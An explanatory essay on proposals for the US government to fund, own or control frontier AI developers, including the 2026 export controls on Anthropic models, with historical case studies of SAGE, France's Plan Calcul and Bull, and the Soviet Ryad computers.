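# What past national computing programs suggest about governments taking over AI development

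## What it would mean for a government to take over AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and several Chinese firms that are some months behind. Since 2024, a growing number of politicians, researchers and executives have suggested that the US government fund this work, own part of it or run it outright.

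Since the 1950s, governments have funded, directed or owned computing programs, including an air-defence network, national computer makers, supercomputers for nuclear-weapons research and, recently, language models. Some met their goals, some failed, and others missed the stated goal but produced something useful. These programs are the nearest available evidence of how well a state would develop AI, although frontier AI differs from all of them in cost and speed.

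Strictly, nationalization is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, but public debate uses the word more loosely. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) calls even equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization. The terms are clearer if "nationalization" means a change of owner and "soft nationalization" means state control over a private developer's decisions about access, release or security without a change of owner. A government can own shares and leave every decision to the managers, or own nothing and still stop a product from reaching its users, as the US government did in June 2026.

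### Degrees of state involvement

Most forms of government involvement in technology stop well short of ownership. The table lists the forms of involvement from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | What the state does | Everyday parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pays researchers to pursue a question and leaves the work in their hands | A health ministry pays a university team to study asthma |
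| Procurement | Buys goods or services from suppliers that it does not own | A city buys buses from a manufacturer |
| Research consortium | Brings rival companies together, often with public money, to share research | Competing carmakers and a transport ministry test battery safety together |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Owns and funds a laboratory that a university, company or nonprofit runs under contract | A town owns its swimming pool and pays a firm to run it |
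| Minority shareholding | Holds less than half of a company's shares | A regional government owns a fifth of the local airport |
| State-owned company | Owns all or most of a company that keeps its own management | A national railway |
| Agency that builds with its own staff | Employs the engineers directly, with no company in between | A city's own road crew fills the potholes |

The order follows who owns the work and who employs the people doing it, but control does not always increase in the same order. A city that buys a few dozen buses has to take more or less the standard model, whereas an air force that is the only customer for a bomber can dictate the design without owning shares in the manufacturer. Shareholdings also give different kinds of control. The US government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel gives it a claim on the profits and a minority of the votes. Its "golden share"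 in U.S. Steel lets it veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. The steelmaker granted the share to win approval for a merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

Such holdings are no longer unusual in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration holds shares, golden shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) in roughly 20 private companies (cited in Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

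### The proposals and their opponents

The current round of proposals began with an argument about security in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter "The Project", Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at all mental work). Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI well beyond human ability would decide military contests, that no startup could protect it from foreign spies, and that no private executive should command it, so the work would have to come under the government's security rules and chain of command. Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalization. The chapter compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin,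 and also suggests a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the state.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The details were milder than the comparison to the wartime atomic bomb project suggests. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for top priority in the Pentagon's system for allocating scarce supplies. In the table's terms, this is very large-scale procurement, with the companies still in private hands.

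By mid-2026 the argument had moved from security towards money and jobs. In June Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, released the text of a bill that would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the shares would go into a public fund with a seven-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund could not sell the shares but would control their votes, and Sanders wants the board to vote against decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs. The bill would also authorize annual spending equal to 5% of the stocks' average market value. Sanders estimates the first annual payments at about $1,000 a person.

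That estimate needs a very wide tax base. Deutscher used valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Half of both companies would be worth about $900 billion, and 5% of that is roughly $130 per American. Sanders also said the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit yet. Half of the voting shares would make the state the dominant owner regardless of what the companies were worth or whether they ever paid a dividend.

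The Trump administration has discussed something much smaller. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In the version under discussion, companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns would fund public purposes such as payments to households. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had floated a 5% stake, then worth $42.6 billion, and that the government might take similar stakes in other developers. Deutscher adds that the plan may need an act of Congress.

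By October there was still no deal. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier developers, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also notes that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a stake in the company. A 5% stake carries very little voting power, so it would give the public part of any profits but leave technical decisions with the developers, unless it came with a golden share.

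Roll Call had thought the Sanders bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, but Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take them over in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. That judgement was about AI law in general, and a tax that takes half of some of the country's most valuable companies would be much harder to pass than a testing requirement.

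In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would go further than any of these plans, but only if the two companies fail in the financial markets. They argue that the government should then take over both companies and split each in two. Research would continue in public bodies similar to the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The data centers would operate like water or power utilities, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on what they charge. Staff would be paid in line with the civil service, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave.

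The condition seems unlikely to be met for now. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever, worth about $81 billion. But the essay also rests on the claim that the United States has a long and successful record with institutions of this kind in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. That historical claim does not depend on the stock market, and historians have written enough to check it, at least for computing.

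Thierer objects to all such plans mainly on economic grounds. Markets reveal which ideas work because many firms try different things and most of them lose. Once the government co-owns AI systems, officials have to decide which firms and technical solutions deserve support, and Thierer expects this to reduce competition and innovation. In the R Street Institute piece, he prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

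David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", worries more about power. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI that could put Americans under mass surveillance, rewrite history and make benefits conditional on approved behavior. Past computing programs can help settle the dispute with Thierer because they show how well officials chose technology. They are much less useful for judging Sacks's fear, which would be more serious if the state turned out to be good at AI.

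### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization began with model testing while the ownership plans were still under discussion. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the developers that let it examine models before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

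On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets out a voluntary procedure. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence service, uses them to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access and that the government helps to choose. The 30 days come before release to these partners, although some press accounts describe them as a review before public release.

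The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Its history explains this caution. Trump had rejected a draft in May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed version was practically the same, and noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

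Ten days later, on June 12, the government took the much stronger step of placing two versions of an Anthropic model under export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 for selected cyberdefence partners with fewer safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

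Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's tests indicated that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws, and the company regarded the bypass as minor. Anthropic is an interested party. The government gave no evidence or specifics at the time, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

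The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing capacity to help them. Anthropic had reasons to settle because it was preparing its share offering and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

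Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although the June 2 order had declined to require approval. Such approval is legally compatible with the order, because the order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. In the same weeks, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

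The episode is good evidence that the US government can halt a frontier product almost at once, without owning shares in the company or passing a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government can direct development. Anthropic's engineers trained the new filter that fixed the problem, in consultation with officials, and the government's rule, which was aimed at foreigners, was crude enough to cut off Americans too. The power to stop a release would not make the state an AI developer unless it could also decide what to build next.

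Since then the arrangement has become more regular and less visible. In August the White House went through a finished framework with a small group of companies, which agreed to it. The White House has no plans to publish the text, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The public does not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how voluntary the system is in practice.

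The Cairo Review expects a staged escalation in which the government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then a say over particular releases, and then an operational role through classified projects and priority access to hardware. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. The analysis also warns that each discretionary intervention makes freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, more attractive to users who fear losing access. China's government has less need to seize its developers because it can already shape them through model registration, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of compute (the processing capacity that AI models need). A blunt takeover could also drive away the researchers it depends on.

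### Six questions for the historical cases

Most of these proposals rest on beliefs about what states do well or badly when they run technical work. We can test those beliefs against past programs if we ask the same questions about each one.

1. **What was the goal?** A network to detect bombers and a plan to catch up with IBM need different yardsticks.
2. **Who owned the work?** This covers the machines and buildings as well as the designs and the code.
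3. **Who did it?** Civil servants, university staff and company engineers have all built computers for governments, often side by side.
4. **Who chose the technical direction?** The owner does not always choose. A ministry may own a laboratory and follow its scientists' advice on everything that matters.
5. **Did a user depend on the result?** An air force that needs a working system notices when it fails. A program without such a user can live on demonstrations for years.
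6. **What came out?** The answer includes by-products, such as trained engineers or methods that other firms took up.

The answers can suggest why some programs worked, but they cannot prove it. Even if each of the first five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 kinds of program. About a dozen cases cannot cover them all, so some features will always occur together. If every success had both a waiting user and private contractors, the list alone could not show which of the two mattered. Governments also did not assign these arrangements at random. They have often stepped in where private firms had already declined or failed, which makes state ownership look worse than it is. Military urgency brings money and patience, which makes the programs that had it look better designed than they were. Historians also bias the record, since they write more books about triumphs and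 fiascos than about programs that did moderately well.

The cases can still support some conclusions. One clear counterexample disproves a universal claim such as "governments cannot build advanced computers". Comparing similar programs with different results also helps. Japan's trade ministry started two large computing programs six years apart, and one did better than the other, so the country and the ministry alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers can sometimes use budgets, audits and participants' recollections to trace how a particular decision within a program led to a particular result. This is usually better evidence than a pattern across twelve programs that differ in almost everything else.

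## SAGE: the US air-defence computer network of the 1950s

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computer centers that the US Air Force built to track Soviet bombers and guide fighters towards them. Work began in 1951, the first center opened in 1958 and the full network was running by 1963. The government paid for the network and operated it, while a university, two nonprofit corporations and several companies did most of the technical work. Air Force and contractor historians left detailed accounts, so we can trace some of the decisions to their consequences.

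### Why the Air Force needed a computer

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. It was also developing bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, visited a radar station and found barely trained operators and equipment left over from the Second World War. The Air Force asked him to lead a committee on air defence.

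The committee found two main weaknesses. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber flying low could slip between widely spaced stations. Operators also reported sightings by voice, which was too slow for a large raid. The committee wanted many radars close together, sending their data over telephone lines to a central computer fast enough to track the aircraft in real time.

Nobody sold such a computer, and the manufacturers Valley called dismissed the idea, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history. In January 1950 a colleague told him about Whirlwind, a machine that the engineer Jay Forrester's team was building near the MIT campus. The Navy had ordered it in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. Forrester had since all but dropped the simulator in favor of a general-purpose computer, and costs had risen so far that the Navy was cutting the budget. Some Navy officials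 thought Forrester was "playing with an intricate toy at public expense", as Murphy (1972) puts it in *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*. The central component of SAGE thus came out of a government contract that was failing to produce the simulator the Navy had ordered.

In September 1950 the team showed that Whirlwind could receive radar signals over a telephone line and display a passing aircraft. The Air Force then asked MIT to set up a permanent laboratory. MIT's president, James Killian, insisted on a study first, but agreed in 1951. MIT ran the new Lincoln Laboratory as a contractor, the same arrangement as at the US nuclear-weapons laboratories. The Air Force's chief scientist had expected the laboratory to need about 100 staff and $2 million a year, but it soon had 1,800 staff and cost more than $20 million a year.

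The Air Force was still divided over whether air defence deserved the money. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that stopping 25% of attackers was already very good, and that US bombers were the better investment. The Soviet hydrogen bomb test that August settled the argument. In October the National Security Council approved a package of air-defence improvements, including automation, at an estimated $20 billion over five years, according to McMullen's official history, *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*.

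### From radar echo to interception

An interception went through six steps.

1. A long-range radar, or one of the smaller "gap-filler" radars between the large ones, picked up an aircraft.
2. A device at the radar site turned the echo into digital code and sent it over a leased telephone line to the nearest direction center.
3. The center's computer combined reports from several radars, so that an aircraft seen by two of them appeared as one track, and worked out its position, speed and heading.
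4. Operators watched the tracks on screens. They picked one out by pointing a light-sensing gun at it, and identified it as friendly or hostile.
5. An officer assigned fighters or missiles to the target. The computer calculated a course and sent it to the pilot, or in newer aircraft straight to the controls.
6. The computer kept correcting the course until the interception, and passed the results to headquarters and neighboring centers.

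The system was "semi-automatic" because people still made the decisions in the fourth and fifth steps. Each center had two identical computers, one working and one on standby. Together they weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes, and on average both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year. If an attack destroyed a center, its neighbors would take over its area. If the neighbors were lost too, the radar sites would have to direct the fighting themselves.

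### Who did the work and who decided

| Organisation | Type | Work on SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Government | Paid, agreed the requirements, ran the centers |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Contractor-operated laboratory | Designed the system and wrote the master program |
| IBM | Company | Helped design the computers and built them |
| Burroughs | Company | Built the coding devices at the radar sites |
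| Western Electric | Company, part of the telephone monopoly AT&T | Designed and constructed the centers |
| System Development Corporation (SDC) | Nonprofit, formerly part of the RAND Corporation | Adapted and installed the programs for each center |
| MITRE | Nonprofit, formerly part of Lincoln Laboratory | Took over the systems engineering from 1959, including the links to weapons |

The Air Research and Development Command, the Air Force branch responsible for new systems, managed the funding for Lincoln Laboratory but could not control it, because MIT could appeal directly to the Secretary of the Air Force. The laboratory was also largely responsible for choosing IBM. Forrester's team visited IBM, Remington Rand and Raytheon, graded them on staff, facilities and experience, and gave IBM the highest score.

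MIT showed its strength in January 1953, when the Air Force was also paying for a rival, less centralized system at the University of Michigan. The Air Defense Command, which would have to use whichever system won, preferred Michigan's. Killian wrote to the Secretary asking for a review and offering to withdraw MIT from the whole effort if the Air Force was not satisfied. The reply was reassuring, and in May the Air Force dropped Michigan, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here", as the general in charge told the Air Defense Command. Valley later remarked that anyone who thought SAGE won on excellence alone was "a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge" (quoted in Rozee's thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital*, 2015).

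Lincoln Laboratory first proposed three computers for each sector, at separate sites so that one bomb could not knock out all of them. The Air Defense Command thought the staff and telephone lines would cost too much and asked for all three in one building. Lincoln's engineers said the switching equipment for this would delay the program by at least a year, and the two sides settled on two computers in one place. The Air Defense Command, as the system's user, was therefore partly responsible for the centers' vulnerability.

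### Late software and a shrinking network

In early 1954 the Air Force planned 46 direction centers, with the first to be ready by January 1957. By March 1955 it had cut the plan to 32, partly because Lincoln's engineers now thought each computer could handle a larger area. Eight combat centers would supervise the direction centers. In the end the Air Force built 24 direction centers and three combat centers.

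Software caused the worst delay. Every center needed its own version of the program, because each had different terrain, radars and weapons. MIT did not want its Lincoln Laboratory to grow, so RAND, a nonprofit that did research for the Air Force, began helping with the programming in April 1955. By December RAND had 500 people working on the program, and within another year it had 1,000, more than worked in the rest of RAND. The group became the System Development Corporation (SDC) in November 1956, with a $20 million contract.

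SAGE fell behind schedule despite these numbers. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that the master program, due that August, would be almost a year late. It had too few experienced programmers, and they had to share one prototype computer with everyone else who needed it. The first center, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, was delayed from July 1957 to July 1958. The finished program had more than half a million lines. Only about a quarter of the instructions dealt with air defence, and the rest helped programmers write, test and document the code.

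The hardware also fell behind schedule. Burroughs had expected its coding device to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 the design had 3,300 and the company had not delivered any devices. Congress was more shocked by the telephone bill, which the Air Force expected to reach $200 million a year.

The total cost is uncertain. The 1954 plan put the 46 centers at $1.128 billion. By late 1958 the estimate had nearly doubled to $2.195 billion through fiscal 1964, for a smaller network, according to McMullen's later volume, *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965*. Popular accounts usually give much higher figures. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1* gives $8 billion to $12 billion and says the true total is still classified. These larger figures may include radars, aircraft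 and missiles that the Air Force budgeted separately, so the $2.195 billion estimate is safer for the computer network itself.

### What industry gained

The clearest technical gain was magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic rings. Whirlwind had relied on storage tubes that failed every couple of hours. When Forrester's team installed core memory in August 1953, the machine ran twice as fast, the average time between memory failures rose to two weeks, and maintenance fell from four hours a day to two hours a week. IBM sold its first commercial computer with core memory, the 704, in 1955, and nearly all computers used the technology until the mid-1970s.

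SAGE deserves only part of the credit for magnetic-core memory. Forrester had the basic idea in 1947, and the student William Papian built the first small array in October 1950, before Lincoln Laboratory existed. The air-defence program provided an urgent reason to make the memory reliable, the money to do it, and a manufacturer with a large order to fill.

IBM gained experience of building large computers in series. It reports 56 machines and 7,000 employees on the project, and the number of machines matches two computers for each of the 27 centers plus two prototypes. According to Lincoln Laboratory's history, the contract played a sizable part in turning IBM from a business-machine company into the world's largest computer maker. The laboratory is praising its own work, but the size of the order makes the claim believable. Ken Olsen, one of the laboratory's engineers, went on to found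 Digital Equipment Corporation, which made smaller computers popular. SDC gave many people their first training in programming when few people anywhere could program.

SAGE is less closely connected to SABRE, the seat-reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines and that came into full use in the 1960s. Both systems linked distant operators to a central computer in real time, and IBM built the machines for both, so some know-how very probably carried over. But we can't tell from this how much later airline reservations would have gone electronic without SAGE.

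No company would have paid what SAGE cost for these gains alone. They are good evidence that a government can speed up an industry by being a demanding customer, but they do less to justify building an air-defence network, since the Air Force could have funded memory research for a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Did it defend anything?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, nine months before the McGuire center opened, and showed that long-range missiles were coming. SAGE could not detect or stop them. Its centers were large concrete buildings above ground, many on air bases, so a few missiles could disable the network before the bombers arrived.

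In 1958 the Air Force planned underground centers with smaller, transistor-based computers, which would have added $272 million, or about 12%, to the cost of the network. The Pentagon cancelled the plan in March 1960 because other military programs had priority. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked whether to close SAGE. Advisers recommended keeping it for use before a battle and moving money to a backup that might survive one. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, some sites stayed in service until 1982.

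Murphy dismisses as hindsight the complaint that SAGE offered no defence against missiles. That seems fair to the engineers, since nobody in 1953 could have built a missile defence. But the Air Force had seen the problem. In October 1952 General Benjamin Chidlaw, who headed the Air Defense Command, recommended developing the more ambitious automated system for use against ballistic missiles and using Michigan's simpler one against bombers by 1955. Meeting that date would have given the Air Force three more years of automated defence while bombers were still the main threat, but SAGE's own delays give little reason to trust it.

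It is also unclear how well SAGE would have done against bombers. In eight prearranged tests over New England in the winter of 1955-56, a prototype sent 62 fighters against 50 attacking aircraft and made 24 successful interceptions. This was well above Vandenberg's 25%, but a nuclear attack would still have destroyed Boston. Later tests reached almost 100% as long as the attackers did not exceed the number of interceptions the system could direct at once, a limit an enemy would have tried to exceed.

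Historians commonly call SAGE a technical success and a strategic failure. The computers were a technical success, but the defence as a whole was less of one, because the Air Force was still struggling to connect its weapons to SAGE at the end of the 1950s. SAGE was probably a strategic failure in the sense that it was poor value for money after 1960. But no attack ever tested the network, so it is too strong to say that it could not have worked.

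### The state as a buyer

The Air Force did several things well. It first paid for a small working version, the Cape Cod System, which linked radars around Massachusetts to Whirlwind by September 1953. From 1955, it stationed about 50 of its own people beside the laboratory to work out how crews would use the centers. It also kept design separate from manufacturing, so IBM had to build to a specification that others understood in detail.

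The Air Force committed to the national network before the full prototype had run. In late 1954 staff at the Air Defense Command suggested finishing and testing the first five direction centers before going further, but the command decided there was no time. No office had technical authority over the whole system of radars, telephone lines, computers and weapons. Makers of fighters and missiles often treated SAGE as a nuisance. The Army resisted letting an Air Force computer assign targets to its missiles until the Secretary of Defense imposed a compromise in 1956.

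An informed buyer is an agency whose own staff can specify, test and reject what it buys. The Air Force only partly met that description because it relied on Lincoln Laboratory for much of its judgement. This became a problem in 1957, when it needed a contractor to integrate weapons with SAGE. MIT was reluctant to let its laboratory give orders to companies that hired MIT graduates. The Air Force sounded out thirteen companies and a selection board chose RCA, but Secretary of the Air Force James Douglas rejected the recommendation. He and MIT agreed instead to move the SAGE engineers into a new nonprofit, MITRE, and 485 people transferred on January 1, 1959.

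It is unclear whether a government-owned and government-staffed laboratory would have done worse. Government staff were capable of some of the work. John Harrington, at the Air Force's own Cambridge research laboratory, developed the device that first sent radar data down a telephone line. But a government laboratory could not have threatened to resign, as MIT did in 1953, and officers who preferred the Michigan system might well have overruled it. Whether that would have been a loss depends on whether the Michigan system would have worked, which nobody can now establish.

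MITRE is a better test of whether ownership mattered, because many of the same engineers worked there for the same customer and the government owned neither MITRE nor MIT. From 1960 the Air Force supervised them much more tightly, pushed them onto projects they disagreed with and discouraged unwelcome advice. Some complained of working in a "goldfish bowl". Murphy argues that officials tolerated independent engineers in the early 1950s because they feared a Soviet attack, and went back to managing contracts as that fear faded. This evidence suggests that the engineers' freedom depended less on who owned their employer than on how badly the Air Force needed them and whether they could appeal to someone above it.

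## State-owned computer makers in France and the Soviet Union

France and the Soviet Union tried to build national industries that could replace American general-purpose computers, a harder task than the US Air Force's purchase of one system for one purpose. Both were trying to catch up with IBM, which in 1964 had announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that ran the same programs. A customer could move to a bigger model without rewriting software, and every program the customer wrote made it more expensive to switch to another maker. A government that took up frontier AI development today would also be entering a field led by private companies.

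### The Plan Calcul, 1966 to 1976

In 1964 General Electric bought control of Compagnie des Machines Bull, France's largest computer maker, and soon dropped two of Bull's computers. The US government also refused export licences for large IBM and Control Data machines that the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), France's atomic energy commission, wanted. The US government opposed the French nuclear weapons program, and the CEA could have used the machines to design a hydrogen bomb. In July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a program to create a French computer industry.

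A new agency under the prime minister ran the plan. The plan's main creation was the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), founded in December 1966. Private electronics groups, chiefly Thomson-CSF, owned CII, so it was not a state company but a national champion, meaning a domestic company that the state supports with money, orders or protection so that it can compete with foreign firms. Public bodies gave preference to CII's large computers, and the government spent more than $100 million on the plan in its first five years.

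CII started by building computers under licence from an American company, Scientific Data Systems. Its own Iris 50 came out in 1970 and the larger Iris 80 in 1971. Both came too late for the hydrogen bomb work that had prompted the plan, since France had tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

The plan left makers of small computers, peripherals and software to compete without protection. French software firms were already thriving, and CII's Mitra 15, a minicomputer introduced in 1971, sold well for a decade. The large computers, by contrast, depended on public orders.

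By 1971 IBM held more than half the market in almost every European country. Maurice Allègre, who headed the agency, warned that Europe would lose its computer industry unless countries cooperated. CII therefore joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a common company, Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. That year Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, an opponent of the Plan Calcul, became president. The electrical group CGE, a CII shareholder, did not want its rival Siemens to dominate the alliance. France pulled out, and in 1976 the state merged CII into Honeywell-Bull. General Electric's takeover of Bull had helped to start the Plan Calcul, and Honeywell, also American, had bought General Electric's share in 1970.

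Economists usually count the Plan Calcul as a failure, and it did fail to create a self-supporting rival to IBM. But it also paid for computer science teaching and for a research institute, IRIA, which is now Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

### Bull as a state company

François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalized Bull in 1982, when the company lost about 1.35 billion francs. New state capital helped it return to profit by the mid-1980s. In 1989 Bull agreed to buy Zenith Data Systems, an American maker of personal computers, for roughly half a billion dollars. Personal computer prices then fell, and sales of large computers shrank. Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 and about 20 billion francs over the four years to 1993. The state put in 11.1 billion francs in 1993 and 1994. The European Commission, which polices subsidies, approved this on the understanding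 that no more aid would follow.

These losses are weaker evidence against state ownership than they seem. IBM, which was private and far stronger, lost $8.1 billion in 1993. Ownership affected what happened after the losses, because a private company with Bull's results would probably have closed or found a buyer. The state kept Bull going but could not give it a stable technical direction. Over 25 years the French champion had relied on licensed American designs, its own designs, a European alliance, Honeywell's designs and then large computers from NEC of Japan. In 1992 IBM bought 5.7% of Bull and supplied it with processor technology.

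The government sold its majority stake in Bull between 1995 and 1997 but continued to rescue the company. It lent Bull €450 million in 2001 and 2002, and in 2004 the Commission approved a further €517 million in aid, which in effect let Bull repay the loan. Atos, a French IT services group, bought Bull in 2014 with an offer worth €620 million.

France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and began to rely on simulation, and from the mid-2000s the CEA bought Bull supercomputers for this work. Bull was a private company throughout that period, so the state met its most sensitive computing need through procurement. The state returned to ownership only when its supplier was in danger, after Bull's parent company, Atos, had run up about €5 billion of debt and needed a rescue by its creditors in 2024.

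The state's first offer for the supercomputer business alone was €500 million, or up to €625 million with later payments tied to results, according to Atos (2024). Atos (2025) reported that the offer fell to a maximum of €410 million after the two sides left out a video-analysis unit that earned more than a third of the division's operating margin. The sale closed on March 31, 2026. Atos (2026) gives the final value as up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on results. The French state now owns all of Bull, which has more than 3,000 staff and had sales of about €720 million in 2025.

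Ministers gave sovereignty and defence as their reasons for the buyout. Eric Lombard, then finance minister, said the state had a duty "to ensure the continuity and development of the country's most strategic industrial capabilities" (Fortune, 2025). Bull (2026) says its plant at Angers is the only supercomputer factory in Europe and that its machines can train AI models. The business also includes the supercomputers for nuclear deterrence (The Brussels Times, *French Government completes buyout of Atos' strategic operations*).

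Orders have been good since then. In August 2026 Bull won a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer in Finland, and in October it announced that it had doubled capacity at Angers, according to Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026). But LUMI-AI's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, will come from the American company AMD, according to Rahmoune's *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros* (2026). France can now build the kind of machine that Washington refused to sell it in the 1960s, but it could not build LUMI-AI if Washington refused to sell the chips.

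### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union had no private computer makers to nationalize. Ministries and the Academy of Sciences owned the institutes and factories, which employed some excellent engineers. In 1950 the government set two teams to work on rival machines. The Strela, from the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction, won in 1954 and went into military service. The Academy's BESM lost, but an improved version became the fastest computer in Europe, as the historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015).

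The state was much worse at making ordinary computers in large numbers. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) put Soviet output in 1972 at about 1,300 digital computers, compared with about 3,000 in Japan and more than 20,000 in the United States. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for data processing, ran for about 20 hours between failures, while American equivalents ran for several hundred. Soviet models could not run each other's programs. Even two machines of the same model often differed, so one factory's program might not work at another.

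Soviet planners responded by copying IBM's System/360. They called the new machines the ES EVM, or Unified System of Electronic Computing Machines, though Western analysts usually called them Ryad ("series"). The date of the decision is uncertain. A government resolution of December 1967 committed the industry to a new family of computers, and the official history cites an agreement with five East European allies in December 1969. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Academy official had leaked the choice of IBM's design around 1964. If so, the decision came soon after IBM announced the System/360 that year.

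Some Soviet specialists found copying IBM's design degrading and strongly opposed it. The argument for copying was that IBM had already proved the design worked, so Soviet engineers could avoid much of the risk, and that compatible machines could run IBM's large library of system software and applications.

The effort to make Ryad computers run IBM software worked only in part. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that an East German model, the ES-1040, loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs without trouble, but that Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the smaller ES-1020. It also reports that Soviet maintenance and software support remained poor. IBM's technical documents, some of them proprietary, had helped Ryad's engineers more than the IBM machines they acquired and studied.

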